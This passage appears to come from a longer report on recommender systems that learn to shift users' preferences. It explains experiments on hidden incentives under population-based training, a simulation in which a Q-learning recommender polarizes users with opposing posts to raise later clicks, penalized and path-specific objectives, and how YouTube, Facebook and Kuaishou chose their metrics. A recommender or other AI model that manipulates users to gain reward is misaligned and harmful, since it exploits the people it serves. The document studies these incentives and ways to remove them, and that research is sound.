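Their main outer loop is population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues developed at DeepMind (*Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, 2017). Researchers normally use it to tune hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that training doesn't adjust by itself.

Several learners train in parallel. After a fixed number of training steps, called the interval, the program scores all of them. In the version Krueger and colleagues use, it replaces the weights and settings of each learner in the bottom 20% with those of one in the top 20%. It then changes the copied settings slightly at random, for instance multiplying them by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continues.

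The score used to choose among models can differ from the quantity that training improves. Jaderberg and colleagues trained 32 models to translate English into German and chose among them by BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality that engineers usually can't train a model on directly. The BLEU score on test sentences was 22.65, up from 22.30 for a baseline that engineers had already tuned heavily. Jaderberg and colleagues call this a "two-timescale learning system", with gradient descent at every step and selection at every interval. A recommender trained on clicks and chosen by the time users spend has the same two levels.

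Copying weights also spreads behaviors found by chance. In Jaderberg's game-playing experiments, when an agent happened to explore a useful part of a game, copying its weights spread what it had learned to the rest of the population. The loop would likewise spread an accidental habit of changing users if that habit raised the score.

### A prediction test and a game against one's past self

In the unit test for prediction, the learner guesses two random numbers in each round and is penalized by its squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for the current round is zero for each. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number, which normally has variance σ², will be exactly zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected penalty now and takes σ² off the next one, so it lowers the long-run penalty whenever σ² is greater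 than 0.25. A learner fails the test if it makes such guesses, because it is giving up accuracy in the current round to make the next one easier to predict.

The other unit test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

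Defecting earns the agent 1/2 more in the current round, whatever it did last time, but lowers its reward in the next round by 1. An agent that always defects therefore averages −1/2, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The agent can't observe its previous move. It learns by REINFORCE, a method that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to ignore all rewards after the current round.

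The names sound reversed because cooperation is the failure here. A cooperating agent accepts less now to improve the conditions it will face later, and the designer of a myopic recommender wants to prevent that behavior.

Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. Under population-based training they often failed, even though the inner training was just as short-sighted and used the same loss and rewards. Failures became more common with larger populations (Krueger and colleagues tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and shorter intervals between copying steps. A larger population is more likely to include an unusual learner that cooperates, and the outer loop then copies it. Shorter intervals give the loop more chances to copy cooperators before ordinary training pushes them back towards defecting.

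### How selection works on a single step

One explanation for the failures is that the outer loop evaluates learners over a longer period than their training does. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusts learners to raise their total reward over the interval. Agents then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step, consistent with this explanation.

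But population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step. It also scored each learner only on its reward in the final step of the interval, so it never added up rewards over time at all. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it exploits a correlation between an agent's current policy and the state that the agent has already created. An agent that cooperates with a steady probability p was just as likely to have cooperated in the previous round, so its expected reward in any single round is

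p − p/2 − 1/2 = −(1 − p)/2

This is −0.05 for an agent that cooperates 90% of the time and −0.45 for one that cooperates 10% of the time. Comparing the two agents on a single round therefore usually favours the one that cooperates more, even though either would have earned more in that round by defecting.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate and earn 0. When one switches to defecting, it earns 1/2, the best score, so the outer loop copies it over one of the others. In the next round, the original defector earns −1/2 because it defected in the previous round, while the new copy earns 1/2 because the agent it replaced had cooperated. One round later, the copy has a past defection too, so both defectors earn −1/2. The remaining cooperators still earn 0, and the loop begins to overwrite defectors with cooperators.

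The correlation can lead an agent to cooperate even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, a method that in this set-up keeps a running average of the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. The agent gave no weight to future rewards and tried a random action 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, it ended up cooperating most of the time. When such an agent starts defecting, it earns 1/2 once and then −1/2 repeatedly, until the average for defecting falls below the average for cooperating and it switches back. However, this failure appeared only when the researchers started the agent in a cooperative state and gave it one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without a starting point of this kind, the agent always learned to defect.

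Short tests can protect users by not rewarding a version for changing them, but only if neither version has already changed its users when the test begins. In the earlier example, the habit-forming version, B, loses the shortest tests if both groups of users start out alike. But if B's users have already spent two weeks with it before the test, B wins on the first day, with about 6.2 clicks per user against A's 5.0.

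### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They run N learners in N copies of the environment and move every learner to the next copy after each step, so each learner returns to the same copy only after N steps. If N is larger than the number of steps between the outer loop's comparisons of scores, no learner meets the same copy twice between comparisons. A learner that cooperates still gives up reward, but the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. Cooperating therefore lowers a learner's standing relative to its rivals, so the outer loop does not favor copying cooperators.

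In both unit tests, swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also worked on Q-learning, where no run ended with an agent that mostly cooperated.

### A simulated news site

The unit tests contain no users, so Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with 10 types of reader and 10 types of article. At each step one reader arrives, and loyal types arrive more often. The recommender is a small neural network trained to predict which article the reader will click. It puts one article at the top of the page, and the reader then clicks an article according to their interests.

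After every visit, the reader type's loyalty rises in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in that article's topic rises by a fixed amount. The program then rescales the type's interests to keep their overall size constant, so growing interest in one topic reduces interest in the others. If a type began with equal interest in every topic, one visit would raise its interest in the top article's topic by just under 1%.

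The researchers ran 20 recommenders, each on its own copy of the site, and repeated the experiment 20 times. In one condition the recommenders only trained, while in the other, population-based training also compared their accuracy every 10 steps and replaced the worst with copies of the best, without changing any settings. With selection, accuracy rose faster. Readers' interests changed sooner and moved further from where they began, and the mix of readers also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a site's audience usually had only one type of reader.

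Readers' interests drifted in both conditions because Krueger and colleagues built drift into the simulation, where every article shown raises the reader's interest in its topic. The experiment therefore tests only whether selection adds to the drift, which it might for two plausible reasons. Narrow readers are easy to predict, so the recommenders whose readers had narrowed fastest may have scored best, and the loop would then have copied those recommenders. Or the loop may have produced good predictors sooner, and good predictors cause more drift, as they did in Jiang's simulation.

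Krueger and colleagues offer some evidence against the second explanation by comparing drift at equal levels of accuracy. Recommenders under selection caused less drift than the others below 60% accuracy and more above it, so better prediction alone doesn't seem to account for the difference. But drift can itself raise accuracy by making readers more predictable, so matching on accuracy can't fully separate the two explanations.

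The context-swapping results are evidence against the idea that the extra drift came from selection for changing readers. With 20 recommenders and an interval of 10 steps, swapping should have stopped any recommender from benefiting from readers it had changed. But it had no clear effect on the drift that came with selection, and it mainly made recommenders learn worse when there was no selection. Krueger and colleagues reply that swapping doesn't suit this environment, because the 20 sites start with the same readers and then grow apart, so the right prediction on one site becomes wrong on another. They may be right, but that leaves no direct test of what caused the extra drift. Copying recommenders at random, regardless of their scores, would have been a useful comparison. The unit tests are much stronger evidence than the news site that an outer loop can reveal a hidden incentive.

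The news result also has limits, since it held only when all types of reader started out about equally common and when loyalty changed faster than interests. In the main experiment, loyalty changed ten times as fast as interests. Krueger and colleagues conjecture that interests must change gradually for the outer loop to exploit the change, because a recommender has to relearn its predictions whenever interests shift.

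### From 20 learners to an A/B test

Population-based training resembles a company's outer selection loop, but several differences affect how much drift it would favour.

Each simulated recommender keeps the same site and readers for the whole run unless the researchers swap them, so selection can reward it for changes it made long before the latest interval. A company that randomly reassigns its users before each test removes much of that advantage. Keeping users in the same test arm for months is closer to the simulation.

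The simulated loop also runs far more often. It overwrites a fifth of its learners every 10 steps, so it completes dozens of rounds before the audience settles into a single type. A company that runs 14-day tests one after another completes 26 in a year, usually with only a few versions in each. The simulated loop also copies weights exactly, so a learner's successors inherit its effects on readers, whereas a company that retrains the winning version may lose those effects.

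The simulated news site selects recommenders for accuracy, and one reader arrives at every step no matter how many reader types have stopped coming. A recommender therefore isn't penalized for driving away nine types out of ten, while a real platform would lose their clicks and watch time. The simulation probably overstates selection for a narrower audience as a result. Selection for habit could be stronger on a real platform, because a habit of returning raises time spent and retention.

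## Simulations of recommenders trained for long-run engagement

Engineers can also reward a recommender directly for later engagement. Instead of training it on the next click alone, they train it to maximize a sum such as

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is engagement now, r₁ is engagement one step later, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later engagement counts. At γ = 0 the recommender is myopic. With γ close to 1, it can gain by giving up a click now for two clicks later. The usual way to train on such a sum is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that bring more total reward. Some platforms use rewards of this kind. At Pinterest, for instance, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes crediting a recommendation with engagement later in the same session.

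A recommender trained for long-run engagement can learn user tampering even when no outer process selects among models, because its own training rewards it for changing people in ways that lead to later clicks.

### How a recommendation affects later clicks

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) traces how this could happen with a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to link a system's choices to their effects and to its rewards. In the simplest diagram, the recommender picks an item based on its record of a user's clicks. The user's response updates the record, and the reward depends on whether the new record contains another click.

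That diagram leaves out the reasons people click. Suppose Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she follows politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add the user's interests to the diagram as a hidden variable. Interests affect clicks, and recommendations can affect later interests, so there are now two kinds of path from a recommendation to a reward:

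recommendation → click → reward

recommendation → later interests → later click → reward

Designers want the system to earn its reward by the upper path, but the lower path gives it a possible incentive to change the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if the system can affect the user's interests and would earn more reward by doing so, though a particular recommender might never learn to do it. They say a recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect interests. This definition is broad enough to also cover a recommender that limits how often it shows a topic so that people don't tire of it.

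User tampering resembles a better-studied problem, in which a system tampers with its own reward function, for example by corrupting the settings that define a good result. A recommender that tampers with users instead changes how likely they are to click, while each click still earns it one point.

This difference rules out several remedies for reward tampering, because they assume that the hidden quantity the designers want to protect doesn't influence what the system observes next. A user's interests do influence the next click, and a recommender that ignored clicks couldn't learn. Engineers might still be able to use one remedy, which is to freeze a model of the user's preferences and reward the recommender for the engagement that the frozen model predicts. But if the user later became interested in politics independently of the recommender, it would keep recommending content that matches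 their old interests.

### Thirty political posts

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a learner would exploit user tampering in a small simulated world. A recommender shows a user 30 posts in a row, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The user has a separate probability of clicking on posts from each source. The five types of user are:

| User | Left-wing posts | Centrist posts | Right-wing posts |
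|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, and caps the resulting probability at 0.75. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can polarize people, though they stress that it greatly simplifies those findings.

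Under this rule, a recommender can get more clicks over a whole session by first showing posts the user is unlikely to click. Suppose that each right-wing post multiplies a strong-left user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.1, a factor invented for this example. A session of 30 left-wing posts gets 30 × 0.40 = 12 clicks on average. If the session instead opens with seven right-wing posts, those get only 0.7 clicks, but they raise the probability to its cap of 0.75. The remaining 23 left-wing posts then get 23 × 0.75 = 17.25 clicks, for a total of 17.95. In a session of eight posts or fewer, opening with right-wing posts would not increase the total.

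The recommender used Q-learning to estimate, for every possible record of posts and clicks, how much total reward each choice would lead to. It never saw a user's type. Large platforms would need a version built on neural networks, but Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the simpler version because it provably converges on the best policy, or rule for what to recommend in each situation. The experiment therefore addresses whether tampering is the best strategy in the simulated world more than whether a real system would find it.

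The trained recommender was then run for 10,000 sessions with each type of user. With the two left-wing types, it showed centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of each session, and the responses revealed which type of user it had. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users rarely click. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the user was now keener on. With right-wing users it did the reverse. The same three phases appeared with four types of user that were not in its training, such as an "extremely left" user who clicks on half of all left-wing posts.

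The recommender mainly recommended what the centrist user already liked. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a sign that it had recognized it couldn't influence centrists. The result does show that the policy depends on the user, but the exception was built into the simulation, since the polarizing rule applies only to left-wing and right-wing users.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the trained recommender with a crude alternative, which shows random posts for the first third of the session and then sticks to whichever source has the best click rate so far. The alternative earned similar total reward without any strategy for changing users. They find this worrying because repeated training kept producing the tampering policy, although a safer one would have done about as well.

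However, the comparison probably understates the benefit of tampering, because the crude policy also gains clicks from polarization. About three of its ten random posts come from the side the user opposes. With the invented 10% factor, three such posts would raise the strong-left user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts from 0.40 to 0.53. A cleaner comparison would use the policy from the paper's own definition, trained in a world where posts don't affect interests.

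The simulation represents interests only as click probabilities, and Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. The result therefore applies to any lasting influence on clicks, including a habit.

### Learning from logs how tastes change

Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote by hand the rule for how users change, as did the researchers who earlier simulated myopic recommenders. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) contrasts such hand-written rules with models learned from data. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a method for learning such a model, which would let a company estimate, before launching a new recommender, how it will change users.

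The method starts from logs of what each user was offered and what they picked. Preferences don't appear in the logs, so Carroll and colleagues assume a formula that links preferences to choices:

P(pick x) ∝ (share of x in the offer) × e^(β × match)

The match measures how well item x suits the user's current preferences, and β measures how consistently the user picks what suits them. If two equally common items have matches of 1 and 0, a user with β = 1 picks the better match 73% of the time, and a user with β = 4 picks it 98% of the time.

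A neural network reads a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over that user's next preferences. The formula turns this distribution into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next offer. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the picks in the logs, and to fit them well, the network has to learn how preferences develop.

To forecast what people would come to want under a new recommender, the program starts from a user's real history and generates an offer with the new recommender. It draws a simulated pick from the predicted choices, adds the offer and the pick to the history, and repeats. The forecast is the average over many runs.

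Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they could check its estimates against true preferences only in simulation. They generated 10,000 histories of ten picks each. The network estimated preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rule for how they change. It also forecast how preferences would develop under a random feed, which wasn't in its training data. That forecast was a fairly easy test, since in half of the histories the recommender made the same evenly mixed offer as a random feed 80% of the time.

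### Safe shifts and the penalized objective

A company can't tell from a forecast of preference change whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues name two "safe shifts", ways for preferences to develop that they are willing to trust, and flag recommenders that take users far from these. This lets them avoid defining bad changes. In one safe shift, users keep their initial preferences. The other is the "natural" shift, which they define as what happens when users get a random feed.

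The distance measure uses the items that users picked. For each item, the program compares how much the user values it now with how much the same user would have valued it with the safe preferences. A large gap means the recommender is satisfying tastes the user would not otherwise have had.

Carroll and colleagues turned this into a training objective by rewarding each pick for three things together:

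value under current preferences + value under initial preferences + value under random-feed preferences

The study compared four recommenders. Two were myopic (γ = 0) and two were long-horizon (γ = 0.99), and one of each pair was trained with the two extra terms. The scores below are averages over 1,000 simulated users. Both training and scoring used the true user rule.

| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
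|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Of the two ordinary recommenders, the long-horizon one earned 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but the items it showed would have had no net value to users under their initial preferences. The simulation represents preferences as directions on a circle, and all users start near 130°. The long-horizon recommender moved most users towards 270°, where β is highest and users choose most consistently. Under a random feed, users drifted the other way, towards 80°.

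The myopic recommender also pushed users towards 270°, though less strongly. Its items were worth 5.71 under the preferences that users eventually developed and 1.99 under their initial ones, a gap of 3.72. The gap for the long-horizon recommender was 7.57. By this measure, removing future engagement from the training objective cut the shift by about half, and the rest occurred without any planning.

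The penalized recommenders lead in the last column partly because they trained on that sum. Their engagement scores are more informative. The penalized long-horizon recommender earned 30% less engagement than the unpenalized one, and also less than the myopic one. A company that chose among the four by engagement would therefore keep the recommender that changed users most and discard the one with the highest summed score.

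The penalized long-horizon recommender also had the odd side effect of choosing items that suited users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28).

A real company couldn't train on the true user rule, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the long-horizon training on the learned model of users. Under the true rule, the penalized recommender scored 15.52 and the unpenalized one 3.36. Estimates from the learned model put the two in the right order but gave the unpenalized one 7.17, more than twice its true score. The estimate for the unpenalized recommender from the earlier round was also too high, at 8.91 instead of 6.33. A company that used these estimates to decide whether either unpenalized recommender was safe enough to launch would have been too lenient.

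### What the method takes for granted

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a simulated world in which a recommender could increase long-run engagement by manipulating users. They adapted the users' behaviour from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. The simulated users lean towards tastes that they expect their future feed to satisfy, and they expect that feed to be an exaggerated version of the current one. A recommender can therefore change what they want by changing what they expect to be offered. Real people's tastes may respond to feeds much less, or for other reasons. The simulation shows that a recommender trained for later engagement will exploit this kind of opportunity, but not how often real feeds offer it.

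The formula for choices is a stronger assumption than it looks. Someone who starts picking chess videos more reliably may like chess more or may be choosing less randomly. Both can produce the same clicks, so telling them apart requires an assumption about β. When Carroll and colleagues gave the network a moderately wrong version of β, its estimates stayed close to those of the exact calculation, but larger errors in β made them worse. A wrong formula also tends to predict choices less well, which gives engineers some warning.

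Economists have long faced a related problem, described in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix. It is hard to tell whether past choices cause later ones or whether both reflect tastes people already had. Someone who watches horror films in May and again in June may have acquired the taste in May or had it since childhood. A model of preference change that attributes too much to the earlier choice will count stable differences between people as influence.

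The random feed is a questionable stand-in for having no recommender, because it still affects people in ways that depend on what is in the catalogue. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, it would polarize users, because a third of the posts shown to a left-wing user would be right-wing. A feed that showed left-wing users only left-wing posts would not change their click probabilities, but it would count as a departure from the "natural" course when compared with a random feed.

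People may also respond to a random feed by using it less. To analyse a large platform experiment, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) uses a model in which users view fewer posts when the feed doesn't match their tastes. Carroll's simulated users, however, must pick something from every offer and can never leave, so their "natural" preferences form under as much exposure as any other feed would give them.

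### What real data would have to contain

Carroll and colleagues validated their method only in simulation, so its accuracy on real people is unknown. Real logs often lack the data the method needs. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) audits a news app's data from the six months ending in June 2026. The app asks new users to state their preferences and lets them revise these later. A history of those revisions could directly test a model of changing tastes, but the data include only each user's latest settings. The logs also record which articles the recommender listed for a user, not which ones appeared on the screen. A model trained on them could treat an article the user never saw as one the user turned down.

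Inferring preferences from clicks requires knowing what people were shown, because a change in the feed can change what they click even if their preferences stay the same. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment in which a temporary campaign on a platform changed people's engagement after it had ended. The evidence points to the recommender as a cause, since it learned from what people did during the campaign and changed how much of each category of content it showed them. Someone looking only at clicks might conclude that the campaign had changed people's tastes. Carroll's method predicts each choice from the items on offer, so it can in principle tell these explanations apart, but only if the record of those items is accurate.

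Another approach is to replace the hand-written user with a language model. *SimUSER* (2025) had 50 such simulated users browse a film recommender that offered only action and horror. They rated 500 randomly chosen films after 5, 20 and 50 pages. They tended to give higher ratings to the genres they had been seeing, especially after more than 20 pages, and often gave lower ratings to very different genres. This matches a known human tendency to like what is familiar. However, a language model might shift its ratings because its recent input was full of action and horror, or because it was trained on descriptions of how people behave. *SimUSER* calls for validation on other data.

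Some simulations still use hand-written rules for how users' opinions change. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) simulates 100 users over 30 steps with a rule that pushes opinions towards the extremes unless the recommender mixes in different content. The simulation can show how a designer might trade engagement against polarization if people followed the rule, but it is not evidence that they do.

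### Leaving tastes out of the score

Penalizing a shift requires a judgement about which preferences are safe. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) tries instead to remove the reward for changing preferences. It calls a part of the world "delicate" if what would be good for it is hard to write down and deliberately acting on it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example, because engineers may have no acceptable ranking of them to encode.

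A path-specific objective rewards a system only for effects that don't run through the delicate part, which here is the user's later interests. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram, the objective keeps the direct path from recommendation to click and deletes the path through those interests. In practice, the program scores an action by the reward it would bring if the user's preferences developed as they would have after some default action.

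This removes the incentive to polarize the strong-left user in the earlier example. If the default assumes that the user's tastes don't change, the 23 left-wing posts that follow the seven right-wing ones count at the original probability of 0.40. The session then scores 0.7 + 23 × 0.40 = 9.9, less than the 12 for showing left-wing posts throughout.

A system trained this way can still respond to changes it had no incentive to cause. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point, and a short route earns 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective is scored as if the person were still on the path, so it goes the long way. If the person has already fallen in, though, it takes the short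 route. Likewise, a recommender could follow a user's new interest in politics, which the frozen preference model could not do, without having any incentive to create that interest.

Farquhar and colleagues tried the idea on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. They treated readers' interests as delicate but allowed the recommender to influence their loyalty, since a site may reasonably earn loyalty by serving people well. They changed the outer selection loop, which had compared recommenders on the readers those recommenders had helped to shape. The new loop compared them on readers' original interests or on the interests readers would have had under a default, such as a random feed.

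Across 100 runs, readers' interests changed less than under ordinary selection, while accuracy stayed about the same. This is better evidence than Krueger and colleagues had that selection rewarded recommenders for changing readers, because the test removes that reward without also disrupting what the recommenders learn. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more drift by the end, because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate.

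However, users' interests kept drifting even after selection stopped rewarding drift. Even a completely random feed caused some, because drift is built into the simulated site. Removing an incentive is enough only if the delicate part of the system, here users' interests, is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it seldom do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable part to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being dropped. They suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable because they already withstand influences from many directions. They add that stability would fail if the content that most interests a person, given their present outlook, happened to radicalize them.

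A company couldn't measure a path-specific score with an A/B test. Beyond a single step, the score combines the results of one action with the tastes that would have followed another, and no user experiences both. Engineers would have to simulate the part they can't observe with a model of how preferences change, and they would again face the difficulties of learning such a model from logs.

### Whose preferences count

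*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy videos. If a recommender shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see them all the time. Bob values the first video at −100 and each later one at +100. The total is positive after three videos, so a recommender that maximizes total engagement over three or more steps should convert him. It should never show him these videos according to his original preferences, but always should according to his new ones.

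It isn't possible to tell from the numbers which version of Bob is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics also fits a story in which the influence seems desirable. If the videos were operas that bored Bob at first and later delighted him, many people would call the change an education.

They compare eight ways to decide which preferences a system should serve, and find a weakness in each.

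| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user's at that step | Rewards moving users to preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Final | The user's at the end | Ignores earlier objections entirely |
| Initial | The user's at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the system | Gives up on improving how preferences develop, and can still reward influence |
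| Constrained real-time | The user's at that step, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | The user's now, looking one step ahead | Can still reward influence, and makes systems less capable |
| Privileged | A single set that someone has judged correct | Someone has to make that judgement |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the user could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

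Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks fit the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. So does an A/B test that adds up two weeks of engagement, because engagement on day 14 reflects the preferences people have that day. A version that changes Bob's preferences early therefore gets full credit for all the videos he later enjoys.

Judging everything by users' initial preferences can give a system a reason to influence them, even though it seems to remove that reason. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he joins, then by this standard the system should keep him that way and win him back if he loses interest. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences would push him into that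 life and keep him there, although he would be miserable at every later step.

Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases with one possible and irreversible change of preferences, that a long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile for the recommender if the changed user yields a higher average reward than the unchanged user ever could. This supports keeping horizons short, but myopia doesn't remove every incentive to influence users. Clickbait earns a click now and loses trust later, so a myopic recommender will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. The best horizon therefore depends on whether the influence increases reward later or does its damage later.

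Carroll and colleagues propose permitting influence only if the user would be at least as well off as without the system, according to every set of preferences they could come to have. A tutor or a therapy chatbot might pass, since people use them to be influenced and may welcome that influence both before and after. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. The test also requires knowing how he would have fared if the system had done nothing, and for a feed that people open every day, a random selection of posts is a poor substitute for doing nothing.

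## What companies recorded about choosing recommenders

The simulations assume that a company selects recommenders by some measure of engagement over some period. Engineers' papers and leaked or court-disclosed documents show some of the measures and periods that real companies used.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and 100,000 or more experiments a year. Typical tests last from three days to three months, and in an earlier survey of 13 organizations, most lasted two weeks or less. Companies care most about results over a quarter or a year, but the participants agreed that tests of that length aren't feasible for routine decisions, so companies run short tests and extrapolate. A typical task is to use seven days of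 clicks, comments and return visits to predict how a ranking change will affect the number of daily users in six months.

### From clicks to watch time at YouTube

YouTube at first recommended videos largely by how many clicks they got, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it began to favour videos that people went on to watch. Cristos Goodrow, who ran engineering for YouTube's recommendations, recalled in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube kept the change, which it wouldn't have done if it had still been choosing versions by views.

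By 2016, YouTube also trained its ranking model on watch time. As Covington and Adams describe it, the model learns from records of videos that appeared on users' screens. A video the user clicked counts in proportion to the seconds watched, and a video the user ignored counts once. The odds that the model learns for a video are

odds = total seconds watched / showings without a click

When clicks are rare, these odds are close to the average watch time per showing. Suppose 100 showings of a documentary bring 5 clicks and 300 seconds of viewing. The odds are 300/95, or about 3.2, and the true average is 3.0 seconds. A clip with a misleading title might get 10 clicks but only 100 seconds of viewing, so its odds are 100/90, or about 1.1. Unlike a model trained on clicks, this one ranks the documentary above the clip.

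YouTube's model is still myopic. Engineers used its accuracy on past data to guide development but relied on live A/B tests for the final decision, since the two didn't always agree. The tests measured click-through rate, watch time and other kinds of engagement. YouTube therefore had a myopic learner inside an outer selection loop, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

YouTube also ran some longer tests. In one that Sigerson and colleagues cite, a more varied home page increased the number of people who watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew over more than four months. The company later added surveys that ask people to rate videos from one to five stars. According to Goodrow, it counts watch time as "valued" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars.

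### Facebook's points for interaction

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021 show how the company scored these interactions (Hagey and Horwitz, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, The Wall Street Journal, 2021). A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a substantial comment was worth 30. The score also depended on how closely the people involved were connected.

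The documents also suggest a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, and staff feared people might eventually stop using the site.

Facebook staff then recorded side effects of the new ranking. Company researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that the ranking had pushed them towards negative messages. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. These are the parties' own accounts of a change in what they posted, not in what readers wanted.

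In 2020, Facebook staff proposed reducing harm by removing a boost for posts predicted to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook removed it for political and health content. But according to an internal note, Zuckerberg wouldn't launch the change more widely if it materially reduced the company's "meaningful social interactions" metric. The note is unusually direct evidence that Facebook could reject a change meant to reduce harm because it lowered a metric.

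The disclosed documents also include a case where a harmful setting didn't seem to help engagement. Facebook gave the angry emoji five times the weight of a like in 2017, then cut its weight to zero in 2020. Merrill and Oremus of The Washington Post reported in *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (2021) that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, while their activity didn't fall. The harm may therefore have lasted for years only because nobody changed the old setting.

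### Training for later visits

Facebook has also used reinforcement learning to decide whether to send or drop each possible push notification, with software described in *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018). Engineers define the reward as a weighted sum of metrics. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), the reward reflects both people's activity on Facebook and the number of notifications sent. The older system was trained to predict immediate responses. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, it couldn't account for value that arrives long after a notification.

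The first version learned from logs of the older system's decisions. Once it was live for a fraction of users, it retrained daily on the results of its own decisions, starting from the previous day's weights. In an A/B test, it initially matched the older system and soon outperformed it. Gauci and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning from its own data. However, people in its test group were also gaining experience with its notifications each day, which could have changed how they responded. A third group that received notifications from a frozen copy of the first version would have helped separate the two explanations.

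Horizon also includes a tool that checks whether a problem suits reinforcement learning. It looks for at least one feature of the situation that the system's actions affect and that also predicts reward. Without one, planning ahead has no advantage over choosing the best immediate action. For notifications, a suitable feature might be how recently someone opened the app. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram, the tool checks for a path from an action to a later reward through a change in the user's situation. The tool doesn't distinguish between changing what people want and, say, making them tired of notifications.

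Kuaishou has gone further and trained a recommender to increase retention by shortening the time between a user's visits, as Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*. A return visit is hard to attribute to individual videos, because people return after watching many videos and for reasons unrelated to the app. The company launched the system fully, and Cai and colleagues report lasting gains in retention and daily users.

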